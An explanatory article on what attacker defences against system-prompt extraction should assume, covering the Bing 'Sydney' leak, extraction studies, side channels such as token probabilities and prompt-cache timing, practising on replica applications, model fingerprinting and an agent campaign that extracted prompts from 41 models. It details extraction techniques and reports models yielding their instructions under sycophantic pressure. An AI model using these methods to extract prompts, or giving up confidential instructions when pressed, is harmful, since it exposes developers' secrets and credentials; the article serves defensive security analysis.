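# What attacker should defences against prompt leakage assume when access is only through an API?

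## What is being protected, from whom, and by whom?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most companies that build a product on one rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They turn it into a tutor, a shop assistant or a coding tool by sending it written instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of whatever the customer types. Customers do not normally see these instructions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes system prompts as defining a model's guidelines, "personality" and guardrails, and as taking precedence over what the user writes.

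Prompt leakage is the recovery of all or part of a system prompt by someone who should not have it, and prompt extraction is the deliberate attempt. Companies have different reasons to worry about it. *PSM* (2025), a paper that proposes a defence, treats the system prompt as the core intellectual property of many commercial products and as what distinguishes them from the generic model underneath. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) lists other sensitive contents: internal policies, configuration, proprietary workflows, and credentials the application uses to log in to other services. An attacker can do damage with a leaked credential within minutes, whereas a leaked workflow is mostly useful to a competitor.

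### Why a model can repeat its instructions

Each time a customer sends a message, the application assembles one long text. The system prompt usually comes first, followed by the earlier turns of the conversation, and then the new message and any documents the application has looked up to help with the answer. The application has to resend the earlier turns because the model keeps no memory between calls. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example: a help-desk system prompt with rules on tone and accuracy, a user's request to classify a film review, two worked examples, and slots for retrieved documents. The model reads all of this as a single sequence, although markers in the text show who supplied each part and providers train their models to give the system prompt more weight.

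Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, put this formally. Let $s_1,\ldots,s_n$ be the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the system prompt, $q_1,\ldots,q_m$ those of the user's query and $r_1,\ldots,r_T$ those of the reply. The model produces the reply one token at a time, with probability

$$P(r_1,\ldots,r_T \mid s, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(r_t \mid s_1,\ldots,s_n,\; q_1,\ldots,q_m,\; r_1,\ldots,r_{t-1}).$$

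Every token of the reply depends on the whole system prompt $s$, which is how the prompt steers the model, but the formula does not distinguish following $s$ from copying it out. The extractor looks for a query $q$ that makes the reply $r = s$ very likely. A provider can train the model to make this reply less likely, but $s$ remains in the model's context.

Without any defence, the probability of extraction can be high. Das and colleagues tried three kinds of extraction query on five models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, and recovered between 29 and 99 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model, the query and the collection of prompts. Those models are now old, but newer ones still leak prompts. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) gives its main result in its title. The researchers planted a secret string in the system prompts of models available through OpenRouter,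 a service that gives access to many providers' models, and had an AI attack them under a human's direction.

### Two public cases

The best-known early leak came in February 2023, a day after Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat, a search assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, obtained the assistant's system prompt. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), the model processed the entire conversation as one document, so Liu could get it to disregard its instructions and reproduce the text that came before his message. The recovered prompt gave the chatbot the codename Sydney and forbade it to disclose the name. It also instructed Sydney to decline requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

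A second student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by posing as an OpenAI developer, which made it unlikely that the model had invented the rules. By that Friday, Liu's original query had stopped working. He guessed that someone had adjusted a content filter, but he got the prompt again with a different approach. Microsoft confirmed the following Tuesday that the prompt was genuine.

Three years later, extracting system prompts had become a hobby. In May 2026 Kevin Schaul of the *Washington Post* published "See the hidden rules behind AI. Then use them to rewrite this article", which let readers edit system prompts and see how the answers changed, according to RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026). The leading chatbots' prompts were available because Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who describes himself as a random guy from Iceland who likes to play with AI, had got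 the chatbots to reveal them. Each prompt ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words, according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek account that draws on the *Post*. Most of the rules concerned personality or company policy. For example, Claude must never reproduce song lyrics, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex must not mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant to the question.

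It is not obvious that anyone should keep such rules secret. RC Trust reports that 89 per cent of participants in the study by Neumann and colleagues wanted more transparency about them. The companies may not have tried very hard to hide the rules, so the two cases are weak evidence of what a determined defence could achieve. But they show that the text leaked even when a company owned the model or had its maker as a partner, advantages that an ordinary business renting a model lacks.

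### Four parties and two doors

Four parties matter for what follows, and they control different things.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Provider | The model's weights (the numbers that training has set), its further training, and the API through which customers rent it |
| Application developer | The system prompt, the way the application assembles each input, customer accounts, logs, and what finally reaches the customer |
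| Defence supplier | A guard (a separate filter or classifier that screens queries, replies or both) or a protective text, with its settings and updates |
| Attacker | Their own queries and accounts, and any model they can rent or download |

The developer and the defence supplier may be the same firm. A third-party defence is any protection from a developer, a platform operator or a security vendor rather than the provider. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* describes the usual position, in which the defender controls the system prompt and the application around the model, but not the weights.

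Platform operators can have more options than developers on a closed API, who cannot change the model's weights. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) considers a company that hosts many applications and typically has access to the weights of the model behind them. Even so, the paper's goal is a defence that works at the application layer and leaves the weights unchanged.

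The attacker can query two services. One is the target application, which holds the secret prompt. Queries sent there can extract the prompt, but they also pass through the developer's guard and end up in the developer's logs. The other is the provider's API, which offers the same model to anyone who pays. It doesn't hold the secret prompt, but the attacker can use it to practise on the same model with a stand-in system prompt, without the developer seeing. The attacker can then try the successful attacks on the real application, perhaps in only a handful of queries. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* notes that the models under commercial applications often serve public APIs as well, so attackers can commonly practise this way, at least if they can work out which model the application uses.

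A third-party defender often has no deeper access to the model than the attacker does. In that case both have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights or internal states. *PSM* describes a defence for developers on a closed API, which searches for a protective text by trying candidates on the model and keeping those that work best. An attacker can run the same sort of search for text that extracts the prompt, on the same model and at the same price per query. Switching to a model with openly published weights does not give the defender deeper access than the attacker, who can download the weights too.

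So if the defender has an edge, it has to come from things that the attacker cannot rent. There are four of these:

- The system prompt itself. A guard that knows the text can compare each outgoing reply with it, while the attacker has to guess whether a reply is genuine.
- Secret settings, such as the score at which a guard blocks a query, or a random string that the developer hides in the prompt as a tripwire.
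- The logs. The developer can see a customer's queries in order, and ten harmless-looking questions may form a pattern that no single one of them shows.
- The power to block: to withhold a reply, refuse a query or close an account.

A given defence may use only some of what the defender can see and control. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, which tries to stop an extraction attempt before the query reaches the model. It relies on the application's gateway, on records that link queries to sessions in the right order, and on the ability to enforce a refusal. AdvGuard reads neither the replies nor the system prompt. This has the practical advantage that the guard never handles the secret, but it also means that the guard cannot compare replies with the prompt. The records are also less useful when queries cannot be linked to the person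 sending them, because an attacker who uses several accounts may appear to be several ordinary customers.

### The parts of a threat model

How much any of these advantages matters depends on the attacker. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and what the defender controls. Recent papers mostly assume black-box access but differ a good deal on the rest.

The attacker in *Just Ask* (2026) knows only that a language model answers through a chat API, and has no information about the model's architecture or defences. A defence-aware attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack against it. Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay safe when everything but the key is public, implies that defenders should assume this second attacker. The attacker in *Just Ask* also faces rate limits and costs, while *Understanding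 and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* allows unrestricted queries.

The treatment of refusals probably matters most. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), an attack ends and counts as a failure once the service's own defence detects it and refuses the query. AdvGuard is instead designed for a response-adaptive attacker, who learns from replies, denial messages and failed attempts. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* also assumes a response-adaptive attacker.

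Whether a guard looks strong or nearly useless can depend on whether the attacker may keep trying after a refusal. Suppose a guard stops nine extraction queries in ten, and every query that gets past it recovers the prompt. If the first refusal ends the attack, the attacker succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If the attacker may keep trying, and each try has an independent one-in-ten chance, then at least one of 22 tries succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{22}$, or about 90 per cent. Real tries aren't independent. A guard that stops one wording will often stop similar ones, which helps the defender, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than chance.

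### Three kinds of recovery

The attacker's goal needs the same care, because "recovering the prompt" can mean at least three things. Here is an invented system prompt to tell them apart:

> You are Pia, the assistant of a bicycle hire shop. Answer in two sentences. If a customer mentions a cheaper rival, offer the code WHEEL15. Never offer it otherwise.

Verbatim recovery gives the attacker these exact words. Xia and colleagues call it formal stealing, a token-by-token match with the original. The match may not be obvious in the reply. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* studies requests that present extraction as a formatting task, so that the reply contains the prompt in an encoded form that the attacker decodes afterwards. It also counts partial and reconstructable fragments as violations. Sometimes only a fragment matters. *Eight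 in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* scores an attack as successful only when the exact planted string appears in a reply. In Pia's case that string would be the code WHEEL15, and the attack would succeed even if it recovered nothing else.

Even for this kind of recovery, the reported success rate depends on the measure. Das and colleagues count an exact match only when the reply equals the system prompt, with no greeting or heading around it. Their attack success rate is looser and counts any reply whose cosine similarity to the system prompt is 0.9 or more. Cosine similarity represents two texts as lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. With one type of query, on the small open model Llama-3 and a collection of role prompts, they report an attack success rate of 98 per cent and an exact-match rate of about 87 per cent.

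An attacker who recovers the meaning learns what the instructions require without getting the exact wording. "Play Pia, who works for a bike rental place, keep it to two sentences, and give WHEEL15 only to people who say a competitor charges less" shares few phrases with the original but gives away nearly all of its instructions. *Just Ask* aims for this kind of recovery. An outside attacker has no original to compare against, so the paper tests for consistency by checking that repeating a technique gives stable results and that different techniques give results that agree in meaning. Von Hagen's copy of the Bing prompt was persuasive for much the same reason. Such consistency is good evidence, though not proof, since a model could presumably invent the same plausible rules more than once.

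Counting shared words is a poor way to judge whether two prompts have the same meaning. In an example from *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, the candidate with fewer of the target's keywords scores higher because it shares more of the filler. A prompt for Max, a pizza shop's assistant who answers in two sentences and offers a different code to a different sort of customer, would overlap heavily with Pia's but reveal almost nothing about her.

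Third, an attacker can recover the prompt's behaviour without seeing its instructions. Someone chats with Pia as an ordinary customer, notices that the answers are always short and include a code whenever a rival's price comes up, and writes a new prompt that makes a rented model act the same way. Xia and colleagues call this function stealing. Ideally, the substitute prompt produces the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. They describe PRSA, a 2024 method that infers a prompt's intent from pairs of inputs and outputs and then generates a substitute, and in 2025 they judged such research to be in its early stages. Later work has more complicated targets. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* studies agents, which choose and use software tools, and makes functionality one of its three measures of success. The recovered prompt should reproduce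 the service's decision logic and choice of tools, so that the attacker can study the copy instead of the original.

Defences against leakage help least here. A guard that looks for extraction attempts may not flag a series of questions about bicycle hire, and a filter that compares replies with the prompt checks only replies that the developer wanted customers to get. Pia gives WHEEL15 to anyone who mentions a cheaper rival, so an attacker can get the code without extracting the prompt.

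## What can an attacker see and do through an API?

Pia's customers can copy some of her behaviour from ordinary replies. Every API returns at least the reply text, and many return more. "Black-box access" can therefore describe both an attacker who sees only sentences in a chat window and one who also sees the probability of each token and how long it took to arrive. A defence that works against the first attacker may fail against one who can read the probabilities.

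What the attacker sees also depends on which service returns the extra information. The provider's API sends its output to whoever made the call. In a target application, the caller is the developer, who decides how much of the output the customer gets and can usually limit an attacker to the reply text. An attacker who calls the provider's API directly, typically to query a replica, sees everything the provider offers to paying customers.

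### Signals beyond the reply

Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, concluded that assistants commonly expose details that would help someone plan an attack, even in plain replies. Its researchers sent simple one-off questions to the assistants on more than 170 sites, without trying to extract system prompts or build up long conversations.

Token probabilities make an attacker's search much easier. Suppose Pia refuses an extraction query. The text of the reply shows only that the query failed. If the API also returns probabilities, the attacker may see that the reply had a 60 per cent chance of opening with "Sorry" and a 35 per cent chance of opening with "You", the first word of Pia's system prompt, so the query nearly worked. If rewording the query raises the 35 to 45, the attacker knows that the change helped, even though Pia refuses again. Separately, attackers can train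 a model to reconstruct prompts from outputs.

In 2025 Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how much the extra signals help an attacker. They attacked models with up to 2,000 queries and counted an extraction as successful when the recovered text reached 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. Across prompt extraction and two other kinds of attack, they needed about a thousand queries when they could see only the reply, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the model's full written reasoning.

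The ratios are probably more useful than the counts. Kaneko and Baldwin tested prompt extraction on open models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families, which are now old. One of their two adaptive methods, greedy coordinate gradient, also chooses its next query using the model's internal gradients, which an attacker can't get through an API. A thousand queries is not a safety margin, since Das and colleagues recovered many prompts with a single query.

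OpenAI has documented an option that returns token probabilities, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of them. Access to written reasoning varies more between models. DeepSeek-R1 writes its reasoning as ordinary text, whereas OpenAI's API can return the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Luna as an encrypted block, as Willison shows with a sample call. The application can send the block back in a later call but cannot read it. In 2026 researchers found that all the models in a family shared one encryption key, so an attacker could give a strong model's block to a weaker model in the same family and get it to reveal the contents. According to OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), the flaw affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and blocks that people had left in public logs yielded passwords and API keys. Willison reports that the flaw now seems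 to have been fixed. Developers are safest if they don't pass reasoning blocks to customers at all, even encrypted ones.

Timing is a weaker signal. Most chat services send a reply piece by piece as the model produces it, so an attacker can see the gaps between pieces. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, says attackers can infer the length and structure of hidden reasoning from token counts, reasoning time and the timing of these pieces. Its claim that they can also reconstruct parts of the reasoning by repeated sampling deserves more caution. If an application passes on the number of input tokens, an attacker can subtract those in their own message to learn roughly how long the system prompt is, which helps them check whether a recovered copy is complete.

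Prompt caches create a timing channel. To save work, a provider stores its internal computations for the beginning of an input and reuses them when a later input begins the same way, so the reply to the later input starts sooner. If the provider shares this cache between customers, an attacker can guess the opening of someone else's system prompt, send the guess through the API, and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone has recently sent the same opening. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) reports evidence of caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI.

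An attacker would find it hard to recover a whole prompt this way, because network delays add noise to the measurements and a cache that works in large blocks gives no signal until the attacker has guessed a whole block correctly. Providers can prevent this leak by keeping each customer's cache separate. A developer who doubts that the provider does this can start the system prompt with a long random string. Nobody else can guess the string, and the application can still reuse its own cached copy of the prompt.

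Refusals also give an attacker information. A denial probably comes from a guard if its wording never changes, and from the model if the wording varies with the question. An almost immediate denial suggests that a guard stopped the query before it reached the model, while a reply that starts to appear and then vanishes suggests an output filter. Sometimes the refusal identifies what went wrong. In the campaign that *Just Ask* describes, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to the compliance framing of one request, so the attacker knew to drop it. Perplexity's search assistant refused direct requests but described its instructions when the wording avoided terms such as "system prompt". A developer can make refusals less informative by giving the same denial after the same delay whatever the cause, though the attacker still learns that the query failed.

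Applications that use tools or several models give an attacker more ways to extract a prompt. *Just Ask* began with an experiment on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in which a main agent hands jobs to sub-agents with their own system prompts. The main agent disclosed its instructions when the researchers asked for them. The sub-agents refused the same request at first, but disclosed their prompts after the researchers told the main agent to use an extraction strategy on them. The researchers collected about 7,000 tokens of instructions from five agents. A guard between the customer and the main agent would have missed the messages that extracted the sub-agents' prompts, because those messages stayed inside the application. If an agent can write files or fetch web addresses, a prompt can also leave by those routes, and a filter that checks only the chat reply may miss it.

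### The query budget

How often the attacker can ask matters as much as what each reply reveals. By the same calculation as for the guard that stops nine queries in ten, even a 1 per cent chance per independent attempt adds up over 300 attempts:

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

A developer who tested such a defence with 20 queries would most likely see no leaks at all, and might conclude that it worked.

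Here too the attempts aren't independent, because the system prompt, model and guard are the same each time. The 1 per cent could be an average over a hundred applications, one of which leaks at every request and 99 of which never leak. An attacker who picks one of them at random would then have a 1 per cent chance of success, whether they made one attempt or 300. Real applications lie somewhere between the two extremes, and a defender can't work out where from the average success rate alone.

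*Just Ask* tests how much an attacker gains from repetition alone. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a known system prompt and scored each recovery by its cosine similarity to the original. An agent that repeated a plain request reached a best score of about 0.80 after three attempts and did not improve by the tenth. An agent that chose among techniques based on earlier results started lower, at 0.76, but reached 0.87 after five attempts and 0.89 after ten. Choosing techniques at random also reached 0.87, but only after ten attempts. Extra queries therefore helped when the attacker used them to try something different. The test covered only one model and one prompt, but the pattern is what one would expect if the results of attempts with the same technique are strongly correlated.

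Three hundred queries is a small number for an attacker. According to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, the model host Groq allows free accounts 30 requests a minute, enough for 300 attempts in ten minutes. OpenRouter allows 50 requests a day to its free models, or 1,000 a day after a one-time $10 top-up. These limits apply when the attacker practises on a replica of the target application. The developer sets the limit on the target itself, and too low a limit will annoy real customers before it stops a patient attacker, who can resume the next day.

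Attackers can also open more accounts. If each account is limited to 50 queries a day, six accounts can send in one day the 300 queries that would take one account six days. Security Arsenal describes scripted campaigns that spread thousands of calls over rotating keys or accounts, although it doesn't document a particular case. Spreading queries this way also weakens detection across a session. Requiring something that takes money or effort to obtain for each account, such as a verified phone number or a payment card, therefore restricts attackers more than a per-account limit alone.

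Attackers run large campaigns against language-model services. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that the security company GreyNoise set up a fake, exposed AI system and logged more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses sent tens of thousands of requests, including trivial factual questions whose answers might show which model was replying. The senders seem to have wanted free access to paid models, not system prompts, but an attacker with the same capacity could send as many extraction queries.

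### A lower bound on queries

Is there a number of queries below which no attacker can succeed? Kaneko and Baldwin answer with information theory. Suppose the secret is one of $K$ equally likely strings, and each reply gives the attacker at most $I$ bits of information about it on average. One bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. After $N$ queries the attacker has at most $N \times I$ bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits how often anyone can identify the right string from that much information. If the attacker is to be wrong no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, then

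$$N \;\geq\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

A discount code of six random characters from an alphabet of 32 has $32^6 = 2^{30}$ possible values, so $\log_2 K = 30$. An attacker who accepts a 10 per cent chance of error needs at least $(0.9 \times 30 - 1)/I = 26/I$ queries. That is 26 queries if each reply reveals at most one bit, and 2,600 if each reveals at most a hundredth of a bit. But if a reply can contain the code itself, $I$ can be as high as 30 and the bound allows success at the first query.

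Real system prompts are not equally likely strings. Many open with the same few words and most contain predictable rules, so the attacker has less to learn than the prompt's length suggests. Kaneko and Baldwin's derivation for strings also assumes that replies are independent draws from one distribution once the secret is fixed, which isn't true when the attacker adapts queries to earlier replies. The inequality still holds if $I$ is redefined as the most that any reply can add, on average, to what the attacker has already learned. Even then, it accounts only for how much information replies can reveal, not for how hard it is to find a query that makes the model reveal any.

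Kaneko and Baldwin's headline result, $N \geq \log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$, is simpler, but it is not true in general. Suppose the secret is only whether Pia has a discount code, with even odds. One truthful reply carries one bit and reveals the secret with no error, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven queries for an error rate of 1 per cent.

Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments support a looser claim. When attacks adapted to the replies, the number of queries they needed was roughly inversely proportional to the information leaked per reply. Attacks that used a fixed list of queries showed no such relation, presumably because they made no use of what leaked. However, the experiments estimated how much the replies leaked about whether an attack would succeed, not about the text of the secret, so they don't directly test the bound for strings.

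The bound means that limiting queries gives a defender a guarantee only if there is also a limit on how much each reply can reveal. A chatbot that writes free text can reveal its entire system prompt in a single reply unless something else restricts what it reveals.

### Spreading the request over a conversation

An attacker who gets a refusal can continue the conversation. In *Prompt Leakage Effect and Defense Strategies for Multi-Turn LLM Interactions* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues tested ten models in four subject areas. When they followed an initial extraction request with a second message that exploited sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give way to the user, the average attack success rate rose from 17.7 to 86.2 per cent.

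This is partly because the application resends earlier turns with each message, so whatever the model has already revealed becomes part of the text it continues. A model that has just described its general purpose is more likely to describe its rules next. A guard that scores each message separately may also block none of the messages when someone asks what an assistant can help with, then what it can't, then how it decides between the two.

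The figures from 2024 don't carry over to current models, since providers have trained many of them against this sort of pressure. An attacker also doesn't always need a long conversation. In *Just Ask*, 33 of 41 models gave an answer that the researchers accepted when asked just once to reflect on their own guidelines, and the other eight needed several turns.

Adapting to replies seems to help most against the harder targets. With three attempts at a known prompt of about 1,200 tokens, a fixed catalogue of requests called Raccoon scored 0.95 for similarity on DeepSeek V3, while the adaptive agent scored 0.75. On GPT-4o, the most resistant of the four models in that comparison, Raccoon scored 0.70 and the adaptive agent 0.73. A defender who tests only with a published list of attacks will therefore learn more about the easy cases than about a determined attacker.

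### The campaign against 41 models

The largest recent campaign, *Just Ask* (January 2026), used a coding agent to attack 41 models through OpenRouter and reported that every one leaked. Twelve were closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 23 had openly published weights, and six were community versions that hobbyists or small companies had trained further. The agent had 28 techniques, of which 14 took a single message and 14 took several. It could make up to 20 attempts on each model.

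To choose a technique the agent used the upper confidence bound, a standard rule for dividing effort between options that have worked and options it has hardly tried. The score of technique $s$ is

$$\text{UCB}(s) = \bar r_s + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}},$$

where $\bar r_s$ is its success rate so far, $n_s$ the number of times the agent has tried it and $N$ the number of attempts in total. Suppose that after ten attempts one technique has worked twice in five tries, and another has failed in its only try. Their scores are about 1.36 and 2.15, so the agent gives the failed technique another chance. As the tries accumulate, the bonus for uncertainty shrinks and the success rate counts for more.

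The rule rarely mattered in this campaign because the agent stopped as soon as it recorded a success, which for 85 per cent of the models was on the first attempt. Only three of the 41 needed four attempts or more. The closed models took an average of 4.8 turns, compared with 2.4 for the open-weight models and 1.3 for the community versions. Whether these figures measure how well each group protects its secrets depends on what the agent recovered.

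The researchers measured success by how closely the texts from different attempts agreed, using cosine similarity both within and between techniques. An average of 0.70 or more counted as success, and all 41 models reached it. The success rate falls to 90 per cent at a threshold of 0.75, 73 per cent at 0.80 and 46 per cent at 0.85. The researchers chose 0.70 after looking at the scores, so the 100 per cent success rate depends heavily on that choice.

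Their own grading of the recoveries is more informative. One recovery, from xAI's Grok, was verbatim. They rated 29 per cent as strong, with specific rules and priorities, and the remaining 68 per cent as weak, with only a basic identity and general statements about being helpful, honest and harmless. Nearly any chatbot will describe itself that way when asked about its guidelines, because it was trained to behave that way and to talk about it. The answers would therefore agree with one another with or without a system prompt.

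A model reached through an API may have no hidden prompt to leak, because the customer normally supplies the system prompt. The provider may add instructions of its own, and xAI has published prompts for Grok, but there is no general reason to suppose that every host of an open-weight model does so. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* avoided this problem by planting a secret first, but the *Just Ask* campaign had no such check that the models it targeted had hidden prompts.

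Some of its results suggest that models were making things up. Eleven of the 41 named the wrong company as their developer, a mistake that a real system prompt would probably have prevented. StepFun's Step3 named three different developers depending on the technique, yet its answers scored 0.77 for agreement, which easily counted as a success. The agreement score therefore cannot be very good at detecting made-up answers.

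The researchers do offer evidence that agreement tracks the truth. The prompt they recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the official one, and in controlled tests with known prompts, agreement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. But all of these cases had a prompt to find. The missing control is a model known to have no system prompt. If the method scored such a model above 0.70, a pass would be almost no evidence that a recovered prompt is real.

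Their tests on finished products are better evidence, since those products certainly had hidden instructions. The coding tools Gemini CLI and Codex CLI have public source code, so the researchers could check the recovered text against the real prompts. With up to 15 attempts, the agent reached a similarity of 0.87 on Gemini CLI and 0.67 on Codex CLI. An attacker who starts with only a chat interface can therefore recover much of the meaning of some real prompts and less of others, which is serious but much more modest than full recovery from 41 out of 41.

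### Leaks that need no query

All of this assumes that the attacker queries the application as a customer would. But the application also sends the system prompt to the model with every request, often through other companies' machines, and anyone who can read the request there gets the exact text. The guard can't detect this attacker, who never queries the application.

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested how often something like this happens. From July to November 2026 he sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a fake secret, such as a web address or a login key for Amazon's cloud service AWS, that no legitimate system would use. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, he sent each secret in only one request to one provider, so when somebody used a secret he knew which route it had taken. *Three breaches,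 endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breaches at providers, stolen prompts, and cases where settings that forbid providers to keep data were ignored.

In the worst case reported in Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the thieves took a couple of hundred keys, tried some within hours and went on to make tens of thousands of calls with them. The provider had rejected some of the copied requests before any model ran, so Moore inferred that the copying happened at the entrance to the provider's infrastructure. Several resellers on a marketplace for model access needed no break-in, because they could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging.

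OpenRouter, which the *Just Ask* researchers used to access their models, removed three of its providers. It also took 125 endpoints off its list of those that promise to keep no data, some only as a precaution, and said the breach had not involved its own systems, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the experiment does not show that every provider leaks. The experiment also does not show that anyone wanted system prompts, because Moore could detect only the use of credentials and links. A thief who just read a competitor's instructions would have left no trace. A developer's tripwires have the same limitation. A random string in the system prompt reveals a leak only if it turns up somewhere the developer is looking, whereas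 a fake credential can raise an alarm when someone tries it.

The weakness may also be in the developer's own systems. Many firms run a gateway, a program that forwards calls to several providers and holds the keys for them. Microsoft (2026) describes attackers who broke into a gateway built on LiteLLM, probably through an interface left open to the internet, and collected secrets from its memory and database. A gateway is a convenient place to screen for prompt extraction, so an intruder may be able to read the prompt from the same machine that does the screening.

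Sometimes the customer already has the system prompt, because a coding assistant or phone app that assembles its input on the customer's device has to contain it. People unpacked Claude Code's published software package and found the sub-agents' instructions inside. *Just Ask* compared its own extraction with that copy and found a similarity of 0.94. Guards on queries or replies can't protect a prompt that the customer has already downloaded. The developer would have to move it to a server and add it to each request there.

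## Does the attacker know which model is in use?

An attacker who has to extract the prompt through the target application can prepare better if they know which model it uses. A threat model can assume that the attacker knows nothing about the model, knows its family (for example, Meta's Llama models), or knows the exact version.

An attacker who doesn't know which model is in use has to rely on requests that work on many models. The attacker in *Just Ask* starts without this knowledge. Such requests exist because language models can copy text from their input. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to show in *RepeatLeakage* that copying does not depend on what a particular model has learned. They gave three open models facts to complete and sentences to repeat, and corrupted the nouns by adding random noise to the numbers that represent them. On one set of facts, Llama-3's probability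 for the right answer fell from 0.92 to 0.40 when it completed the fact, but only from 0.75 to 0.69 when it repeated the sentence. This is weak evidence, because the test checked only the first token of the repeated sentence and never corrupted that token. But Peng and colleagues also used a request based on repetition to obtain system prompts from applications in OpenAI's GPT Store.

Knowing the model family lets the attacker start with techniques that suit it. In tests with a known prompt, the *Just Ask* agent came to favour requests framed as API documentation on Claude Sonnet 4, and requests for structured data on GPT-4o. Knowing the family in advance probably helps only a little here, since the agent worked out these preferences from the replies alone. It also helps the attacker choose a surrogate, a model they control and use in place of the target. Related models often share training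 data and split text into tokens in the same way, so an attack developed on one is more likely to work on another.

An attacker who knows the exact model version can practise on that model. If its weights are public, they can download it and use its gradients to improve an attack. If it is closed, they can pay the provider for access and build a replica of the application.

### Practising on a replica

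A replica is the provider's model with a system prompt the attacker wrote. To attack Pia, the bicycle shop's assistant, an attacker might write twenty prompts for shop assistants, each with a persona, a few rules and a discount code. They would try each extraction request on all twenty, keep the requests that recover the most prompts, and reword those to try to improve them. Because the attacker wrote the prompts, they can score every reply exactly, which they can't do on the target. Most of the thousand or so queries that Kaneko and Baldwin needed without token probabilities could go to replicas instead of Pia.

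*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes this plan and points out that it avoids the application's rate limits and monitoring. Providers also have rate limits and can close accounts, but an attacker who sends test queries to a chatbot with a made-up prompt looks much like a developer testing a product.

They demonstrated the plan on their own deployment of HuggingChat, an open-source chat application, running Microsoft's open model Phi-3-mini. They identified the model from its replies, optimised an attack on a local copy, and then used it successfully on the application. The attack hid instructions in a web page and did not extract the prompt, though they note that the same approach applies to prompt leakage.

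### Identifying a model from its replies

An attacker can't rely on an application's answer when asking which model it uses. In the *Just Ask* campaign, eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. Five of the eleven named OpenAI at least once, though OpenAI had made only three of the 41. Six never gave the right answer, and only three corrected their answer when the researchers gave them information about the API endpoint. The likely cause is that companies train models on text generated by other companies' models.

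The paper's list of models that misidentify themselves includes none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so asking a model what it is may be more reliable for the models that businesses commonly rent. But the answer rarely includes the version. Only one of the 42 models that Pasquini and colleagues tested correctly gave its exact version. A developer can also put a false name in the system prompt, and Pia would presumably answer "Pia".

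A false answer can still identify a model if few other models give it. Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, for example, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly gave its name as Phi. Fingerprinting uses such differences to identify a model from the pattern of its replies to several questions.

To identify a model, the LLMmap tool sends it eight questions, chosen from about 50 candidates because the answers differ between models but stay much the same whatever a model's system prompt. The candidates included questions about the model's origin and training, harmful requests, and sentences that mix languages. Harmful requests are useful because models word their refusals differently and system prompts seldom change the wording. The tool converts each question and reply into a list of numbers, and a small neural network uses the lists to pick the most likely model.

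Pasquini and colleagues trained and tested this network on simulated applications with many system prompts and sampling settings (which control how randomly the model chooses its next token). Some applications also used retrieved documents or step-by-step reasoning. No training prompts appeared in the tests. The tool identified the right version 95.3 per cent of the time with all eight questions, and about 90 per cent of the time with the first three.

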